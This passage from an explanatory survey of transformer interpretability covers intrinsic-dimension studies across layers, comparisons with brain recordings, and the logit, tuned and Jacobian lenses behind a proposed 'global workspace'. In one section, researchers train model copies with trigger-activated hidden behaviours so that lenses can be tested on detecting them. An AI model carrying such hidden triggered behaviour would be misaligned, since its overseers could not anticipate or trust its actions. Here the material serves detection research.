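2. If the density of points is constant within the ball, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, so the chance that $r_1$ is smaller than $r_2/\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$.
3. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ therefore exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. This means that its logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$.

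Turning this around gives the estimate:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

A mean of 0.5 gives two dimensions, and a mean of 0.1 gives ten. In ten dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 10% further away than the first. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Neural Network Ensembles* explains that Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms, but both versions estimate the same $d$. A later method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

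Principal components count something different, the straight directions that a cloud occupies. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two components, and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs about six. Researchers often summarise the components with the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

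### A peak before the final layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied GRIDE to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. These models all have 32 layers and represent each token as a vector with 4,096 coordinates. They sampled 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and recorded the vector at the last token. The last token can draw on the whole passage through attention, and using it avoids the massive activations at the first token.

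In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 7 to layer 20. In OPT, it peaked later, in layers 17–23. When the researchers shuffled the words in the texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it emerged gradually during training. The peak therefore reflects something the models learn about language.

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on every layer. As the dimension rose, the probes became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. Probes for detecting two swapped words, a word that didn't fit the sentence, or two clauses in the wrong order reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak, as did classifiers for sentiment and toxicity. In OPT, where the peak comes later, they also improved later, which is good evidence that the improvement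 and the rise in dimension go together.

Passages that were close together in one model's peak layers also tended to be close together in another's. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better (a correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error), but the correlation is based on only 15 points, from five models on three text collections.

Later studies found the same general pattern. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 100-word passages and found that the dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model, with another peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak dimension of 19–22 in six models whose residual streams have 768 to 2,048 coordinates, so wider streams don't seem to produce higher peaks.

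The result can reverse when the vectors come from a different source. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3 and collected a vector at every step while the model wrote out solutions to maths problems. The dimension fell in the middle layers. Steps within a solution vary in different ways from unrelated passages, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results. But Zhang and colleagues interpret low dimension in the middle layers as a sign of abstraction, while Cheng and colleagues interpret high dimension there the same way, so dimension alone can't show which layers do abstract processing.

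### The match with brain recordings

Vectors from a language model can predict a person's brain activity as they listen to the same words, and vectors from middle layers usually predict it best. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested whether these layers also have the highest dimension. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories, and trained a linear map from each layer's vectors to the activity at each point in the brain.

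Across three sizes of OPT, a layer's intrinsic dimension (adjusted for model width) had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the layer predicted brain activity. The table shows the correlations within each model, averaged over points in the brain.

| Measure of dimension | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
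| Components needed for 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In OPT-1.3b, the fit to brain activity was best at layer 17, the same layer where the next token started to become much easier to read from the vectors. Cheng and Antonello conclude that models resemble the brain because both build up abstract features, rather than because both predict the next word.

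The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. A model has only a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers are similar, so any two quantities that rise and fall once across the layers will correlate strongly. The peaks also don't always coincide. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared vectors for image captions with brain activity and found that the best-matching layers came after the phase of high dimension.

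### Longer vectors and larger distances

Residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer, partly because each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the existing vector, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) measured in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. By the Pythagorean theorem, adding a perpendicular update of length 4 to a vector of length 3 gives a vector of length 5.

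*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) examines how this growth affects the estimates in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Longer vectors don't change the estimate if all distances grow by the same factor. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2. The ratio of these distances gives an estimate of 5.5 dimensions, and tripling both leaves it unchanged. But adding 2 to both, which makes them 3 and 3.2, raises the estimate to 15.5.

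In the early layers of all three models, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one and raised the estimated dimension. In later layers, the distances to more distant neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell. The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the peak shows variance spreading over more directions and then concentrating again. The brain study's results are consistent with this, since counting principal components worked about as well there as intrinsic dimension.

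They also argue that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and no map with that limit can turn a line into a surface. This argument has a gap for language models, because attention brings in information from other positions. If every passage ended in "the" at the same position, the last-token vectors would start out identical and then spread apart as attention added information from earlier tokens.

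Their other argument does apply to language models. The vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many passages of a given length. Their representations therefore form a finite set of points in every layer, and such a set has a true dimension of zero. An estimate of ten can therefore only describe the cloud at the scale of the distances between the sampled passages, much as a ball of thread looks three-dimensional from a distance.

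### How the last word changes the estimate

The measured dimension also depends on the choice of passages. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares passages ending in nouns with passages ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the sample had 25 different words of each kind and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

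This happens because vectors for the same word in different contexts cluster together. Suppose 10,000 passages end in 100 different nouns, with 100 passages for each. If the method compares the 64th and 128th neighbours, the 64th can still belong to the same noun, but the 128th can't, because only 99 other passages end in that noun. With fewer nouns, both neighbours usually come from the same cluster, and the estimate reflects how much context changes one word's vector. With many more nouns, both neighbours come from other clusters, and the estimate reflects how the vectors for different words are arranged. For $N$ passages and a method that uses neighbours up to the $k$th, the change from one case to the other begins at about $N/k$ different words.

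Osman and colleagues confirmed this in eight models. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it doesn't seem to depend on the choice of words. At the switch itself, another, sharper peak appeared near the end of the network, which they attribute to clusters loosening in the last layers. This might also explain some of the late peaks in other studies, but they didn't test those datasets.

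### Three studies of how a prediction takes shape

Three studies from 2026 describe the geometry of the stream in relation to the model's final prediction.

Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and divided their layers into three phases. For each layer, they trained a linear correction that makes the vector readable to the unembedding, and found the directions that the correction changes most. They then measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers. On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed fairly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%.

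The layers fell into three phases, which have been interpreted as collecting candidates for the next token, choosing between them, and writing the chosen token in a form that the unembedding can decode. The representations spread over more directions during the first phase and then mostly stopped spreading. In the last phase, the updates to them became up to ten times as long and used fewer directions. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belonged to the middle phase.

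The boundaries are less certain than the overall pattern. The method places exactly one boundary in each half of the network, so it would return three phases even if the changes were gradual. The similarity might also fall at the end because the vectors are already almost readable there, leaving little to correct.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the token that the model finally predicts. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda divided the vectors at each layer into four parts:

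1. The part along the unembedding direction of the predicted token, which has one dimension.
2. The directions in which the rest of the vector varies most between prompts. On 224 prompts with one-token answers, these had a participation ratio of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models.
3. The next most variable directions, with a ratio of about 10.5.
4. Everything else, which covers thousands of directions but had a ratio of only 33 to 65.

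The parts that Guda describes as close to the prediction therefore have fewer than 20 effective dimensions in total, and wider models didn't have more. But the number depends strongly on the prompts. On openings of stories and other open-ended texts, the ratio for the most variable directions rose from about 4 to an average of 13.6, and to 23.4 in one model.

"Close to the prediction" is also slightly misleading. Guda selected these parts for their variance, and all of them except the predicted token's own direction are perpendicular to that direction by construction. The result mainly shows that a few directions account for most of the variation between these prompts.

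Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how soon a vector begins to resemble its own final state. They ran six models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,024 passages of 256 tokens. At each layer, they compared a passage's current vector with the final vectors of all 1,024 passages and counted how many of the other 1,023 were closer to it than the passage's own final vector.

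From the first layer on, a vector was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative. But in five of the models, hundreds of individual alternatives remained closer than the final state in straight-line distance through much of the network. The number often fell earlier when only directions were compared. Some alternatives stopped being closer while others became closer, which could not happen if the vector moved straight towards its final state.

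The two measures differ because vectors grow longer. If the current vector is $s$ times as long as the final one, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then

$$\frac{(\text{distance})^2}{(\text{final length})^2} = s^2 + 1 - 2sc$$

The result is 1 with $s=0.4$ and $c=0.2$, and still 1 with $s=0.8$ and $c=0.4$, although the cosine has doubled. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, vectors turned towards their final direction while the distance hardly changed, so measuring only distance would have missed the turn.

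### Do the phases match?

The four main descriptions agree only in part.

| Study | What it measures | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors | High from about 20% to 60% of depth, but from 53% to 72% in OPT |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions that a trained correction changes most | Boundaries at about 20% and 79% of depth |
| Guda | Variation between prompts, after removing the predicted token's direction | Similar division at every depth |
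| Mudarisov and colleagues | Closeness to the vector's own final state | Gradual change, with timing that depends on the model and measure |

The best match is at about 20% of depth, where the high-dimensional phase begins in four of Cheng and colleagues' models and Lombardo and colleagues place their first boundary. Both studies found that vectors spread over more dimensions up to roughly this point. After that their findings differ, because the intrinsic dimension falls well before Lombardo and colleagues' middle phase ends. The two studies also have no models in common. Guda divides the vector within each layer into parts, rather than dividing the layers into phases.

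### Why shape doesn't show what a model uses

The shape of a cloud of vectors is only loosely connected to what a model does with it, as two thought experiments show. If you rotate all the vectors at layer 15 in the same random way but leave the later layers unchanged, every distance, length and estimate of dimension stays the same, but the later layers read the wrong directions and the model predicts badly. If you instead multiply each vector by its own random factor, the distances change, and usually the estimated dimension does too, but the next layer receives the same input as before because normalization removes the length.

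Directions with little variance can also matter a lot. Guda scrambled the directions of the large remainder in an early layer while roughly preserving its length. This changed the next-token predictions 50 to 1,000 times as much as interventions on the most variable directions. Halving the remainder's length had about a sixtieth of the effect of scrambling it. The rest of the vector can therefore be important even when the participation ratio is low, though the experiment doesn't show that each direction in the remainder matters more, because the remainder is much larger than the other parts.

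Removing components can show which layers a task depends on, but not whether the dimension of those layers matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the attention heads in Gemma3-12B-IT that most strongly combined information from other heads, reasoning accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They selected these heads by how their outputs changed together over time, not by the dimension of any layer. To test more directly whether dimension matters, Cheng and colleagues propose limiting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes language.

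## Reading words from the middle layers with the Jacobian lens

A lens helps show what a vector from the middle of the network contains by translating it into words. The vector's dimension doesn't provide this information. The unembedding already translates the final vector into words, but middle layers may store information in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

Three lenses deal with this problem in different ways. The newest, the Jacobian lens, often finds intermediate steps that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to reach an answer but never writes down. There is good evidence that the model depends on many of these steps. It is less clear whether the directions the lens reads form a "global workspace" like the one some neuroscientists propose for the brain.

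### Three lenses

The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

This works reasonably well in late layers, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites evidence that it is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

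The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at predicting the next token, but the middle layers sometimes compute something else.

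Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the correction from cause and effect instead. If you change a stream vector slightly, the final vectors at the same position and at later ones change too. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes for very small steps. The Jacobian lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

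$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\quad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second formula becomes the logit lens. In the last few layers, little computation is left, so $J_\ell$ is close to the identity and all three lenses agree.

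Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding takes the score for "the" from dimension 1 and the score for "spider" from dimension 2. Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives a middle-layer vector $h_\ell = (2, 0.5)$ a score of 2 for "the" and 0.5 for "spider". But if the later layers swap the two dimensions on average, then $J_\ell h_\ell = (0.5, 2)$, and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first. The direction for "spider" in this layer is therefore dimension 1. In general, each token's direction is its row of $W_UJ_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call its lens vector.

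Averaging over many passages shrinks effects that depend on the prompt. A "spider" direction might raise the score for "8" only when the question is about legs. If it raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of 100 passages and the score for "8" by 5 in only two of them, the average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.1 for "8".

The Jacobian also includes changes in where later heads attend, but holding the attention patterns fixed gave similar readouts.

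### How the lenses compare

One prompt requires Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network, but later showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through. In early layers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens only because of the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

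Gurnee and colleagues then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, but it only modestly outperformed the logit lens on two of them, including the two-step questions. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

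They also say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably, and is very useful in practice. Earlier logit lens results are therefore not obsolete, especially for late layers.

### From noise to concepts to the next token

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they contain concepts related to what the model is doing, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they switch to the model's prediction for the next token.

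For example, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" in a range of layers, until the rest of the word replaced it near the final layers.

In arithmetic, the order of the readouts matches the order of the calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers also changed each number in the stream by adding the difference between two average vectors. Changing 21 altered the answer when they did it around 71% of the way through, but not earlier or later. Changing 42 altered the answer at around 79%.

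The noise in the early layers could mean that the first third of the model contains no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read such concepts there. To look for a change between layers without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with varying mixtures of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the stream vector shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model onwards, it stayed near one country's vector and then jumped to the other's.

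So something does change at this depth, but the jump doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing readable. Studies of dimension in other models found an earlier boundary, at about 20% depth.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can produce any vector. A combination is informative about the model only if it uses few lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors you can build by adding at most $k$ lens vectors with positive weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25.

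For example, in a two-dimensional stream with lens vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the J-space for $k=1$ consists of three rays. The vector $(3,4)$ lies on one of them because it is five times the third lens vector. Since $(4,1)$ lies on none of the rays, its J-space part is the nearest point on any of them, $(4,0)$, and the remainder is $(0,1)$.

In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active at once, counting up to the point where adding another improved the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction did. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

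Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readouts at any point included only about six of the words it had read so far, with one or two in any single layer. When the list consisted of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readouts within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The readouts seem to represent the category through its members.

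### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the stream. If the columns of $V$ are the lens vectors of the two concepts, and $V^{+}$ is the matrix that reads off how much of each is present, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. If the lens vectors are the first two axes of a three-dimensional stream, $(3, 0.5, 2)$ becomes $(0.5, 3, 2)$. Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

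In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. After they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, the new item was among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

They then split concept vectors into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. They computed each concept vector by recording the stream just before the model's response to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping along it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though all the changes were the same size.

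This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Questions with a hidden intermediate step are a stronger test, because the word the researchers swap is not the answer.

### Two-step reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

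Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer directly because the lens vector for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

For another 90 prompts, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the stream over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average across all concepts. The J-space part of these directions typically explained 10–15% of their variance. The table compares the results with those of the naming test.

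| What the researchers swapped | Naming test: new item in top five | Two-step test: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else in the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 28% figure shows that the larger remainder contains usable information about the concept. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly when later layers convert it into the J-space part.

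The model can also use a single lens vector to answer several kinds of question. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers, whose lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't identify.

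### Which components read and write these directions

If many parts of the model use the J-space, its directions should be unusually well connected in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues passed directions through the next MLP layer and measured the length of each output. In the middle layers, lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as those from random directions, while the directions that single neurons write produced outputs close in length to the random ones.

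Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a factor of about 100 for how many components connect to the directions in some parts of the network. This factor doesn't measure how much the next layer amplifies them.

Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying this content between positions. The researchers selected the top 1% of middle-layer heads based on how strongly their OV circuits pass on lens vectors and how recognisable each vector remains. After they removed these heads, 67% of the top 25 readout tokens remained in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

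The same heads mattered when the researchers added a concept to the residual stream while the model read a question, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. It named the concept in 54% of trials normally, but in 9% without these heads.

Lens vectors were more strongly connected to the heads' value and output matrices than to their query and key matrices. The J-space therefore seems to matter more for what heads copy than for where they attend.

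The lens is defined to find directions with large effects on later layers, so we should expect those layers to respond strongly to them. But $J_\ell$ depends only on the layers after $\ell$, so the definition doesn't explain why earlier MLP neurons also write disproportionately along these directions. This pattern in the earlier neurons is better evidence that the model itself makes particular use of them.

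### Information that the lens misses

A model can use information that never appears in the readouts. In the line-breaking task, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage and broke the lines in roughly the right places, even though the number of characters in the line was absent from the J-space. Swapping the lens vectors of counts in the forties with those of counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line.

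When the researchers asked the model how many characters the line had, numbers appeared in the readouts at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The curve that represents the character count can therefore guide line breaking without being readable by the lens.

Information can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. While the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever the researchers asked. When they swapped it for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

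In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because it could read intermediate results from the text.

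### What the lens selects

The average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the size of its average effect is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

- $a(v)$ is the average size of the change in the final vectors.
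- $\rho_\tau(v)$ measures how consistent the change is across later token positions, from 0 to 1.
- $\rho_c(v)$ measures how consistent it is across different texts, also from 0 to 1.

Suppose a small change along $v$ moves the final vector by 4 units in each of two texts. If the movements are in the same direction, the average is 4 and $\rho_c$ is 1. If they are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the average is $(2,2)$, with a length of 2.8, and $\rho_c$ falls to 0.71. If they are in opposite directions, the average is zero and the lens can't detect $v$, however important it is in each text.

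The theory helps explain why the J-space accounts for so little variance. None of the three factors depends on how much the stream normally varies along $v$, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a selected direction can account for almost any share of the variance.

It also offers a simpler explanation for some workspace-like properties. The lens favours directions with lasting effects, so it tends to find a document's topic before it finds grammatical information that changes with every word. This could partly explain why the same concepts stay in the readouts over many tokens. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether a workspace exists.

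They tested the theory on four open models, including Qwen3-14B. The main directions of $J_\ell$ were more consistent across positions and texts than random directions were. In small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, the lens ranked the hidden variables largely in the predicted order. However, the open-model tests used one dataset and one layer, and the theory describes the main directions of $J_\ell$ rather than sparse combinations of lens vectors.

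### Tests on an open model

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well the Jacobian lens translates weight changes in Qwen3.5-4B into words. They trained copies of the model to have hidden behaviours, such as steering an answer towards a particular topic, that appear only after a trigger. They then took the main directions in which training had changed the weights and checked how highly each lens ranked a word that names the behaviour.

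The Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely gave a better rank when all the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, did better. It divides a layer's activations into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group, and adds up the results with different weights:

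$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, so groups that give incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The J++-lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and placed it in the top ten in 11. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both newer lenses gave mixed results.

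These experiments don't test whether Qwen has anything like a workspace. The evidence for a workspace comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have the same structure.

### Concepts that need more than one token

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". The lens in the tangent-space analysis of curved representations has a similar limit. A readout is also only a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

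Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. If $\mu_w$ is the average stream vector at the end of these passages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words, the direction for $w$ is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

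where $\lambda$ plays the same role as the penalty in ridge regression.

The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens became much less reliable as words got longer. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". The template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

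### Is it a global workspace?

In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work mostly separately. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar role, because the model can report its contents, change them on request and use them for different tasks, while much routine processing does not use it.

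Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and in competition with other information. The jump between two countries in the mixed-embedding experiment resembles this, but Dehaene and Naccache say it still needs a full demonstration.
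- Human working memory typically holds three or four items, far fewer than 25 lens vectors. The gap is smaller if the vectors represent only one or two ideas per layer.
- The theory predicts brain cells with long connections that are dedicated to the workspace. The J-space uses the same coordinates as everything else in the stream.
- Loops between brain areas keep information active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, although successive layers and the text it has already written can partly replace them.

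Their commentary isn't fully independent, because it developed through several exchanges with the Anthropic team, who added experiments in response. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5 had to think about a concept while solving an arithmetic problem. The correct result appeared near the top of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only task. When the model had to think about two concepts instead, the concepts barely interfered with each other.

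Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that this will remain a separate question once researchers understand how such systems process information.

The evidence is stronger for a shared set of directions than for a distinct workspace with clear boundaries. The limit of 25 vectors is somewhat arbitrary, and in some layers the best-aligned sparse autoencoder features were amplified even more than the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the real workspace, but it could also mean that the model has no sharp division between workspace directions and other directions.

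The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks also needs a definition that doesn't rely on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and they suggest that tasks that don't depend on it could count as automatic. With that definition, no experiment could contradict the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache propose tests from human research that avoid this problem by deciding in advance which tasks should need a workspace. In one version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

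## Models with more than one residual stream

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that each token has one residual stream and that every layer adds its output to it with a weight of one. Some large models from 2026 instead keep four streams for each token, and others vary how much each layer reads from each earlier layer. Early research on trained models suggests that the streams partly duplicate one another and that a typical layer reads mainly from one or two of them.

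### Hyper-connections

A single running total has a drawback. By layer 30, the output of layer 3 is still part of the sum, but a layer can recover it only if later outputs haven't drowned it out, as Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, point out. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore keep several parallel streams for each token, usually four. If $X_l$ is a table with one stream in each row, and $F_l$ is an attention or MLP layer, the two update rules are

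$$\text{standard: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l) \qquad\quad \text{hyper-connections: } X_{l+1} = B_lX_l + C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

The new rule has three learned parts:

- The read weights $A_l$ combine the streams into one vector, which becomes the layer's input.
- The write weights $C_l$ set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream.
- The mixing matrix $B_l$ moves content between the streams.

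Suppose a model has two streams, $(4,0)$ and $(0,10)$, and a layer's read weights are 0.5 and 0.1. The layer receives the weighted sum $0.5(4,0) + 0.1(0,10) = (2,1)$. If its output is $(1,1)$ and the write weights are 1 and 0.2, it adds $(1,1)$ to the first stream and $(0.2,0.2)$ to the second. The layer still works on a single vector of the usual width.

All three sets of weights can depend on the token's current streams. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding, and none has a fixed role, unlike the protected stream in Ledger Residuals.

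### Why the mixing matrix needs a constraint

The mixing matrices of successive layers multiply one another, so small errors can compound. Take these two matrices:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $M$ adds up to 1.1, so if both streams contain the same vector, every multiplication by $M$ makes it 10% longer. A model with 43 attention layers and 43 MLP layers multiplies by $M$ 86 times, which makes the vector about 3,600 times as long even if the layers add nothing. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that training with unconstrained hyper-connections often became numerically unstable.

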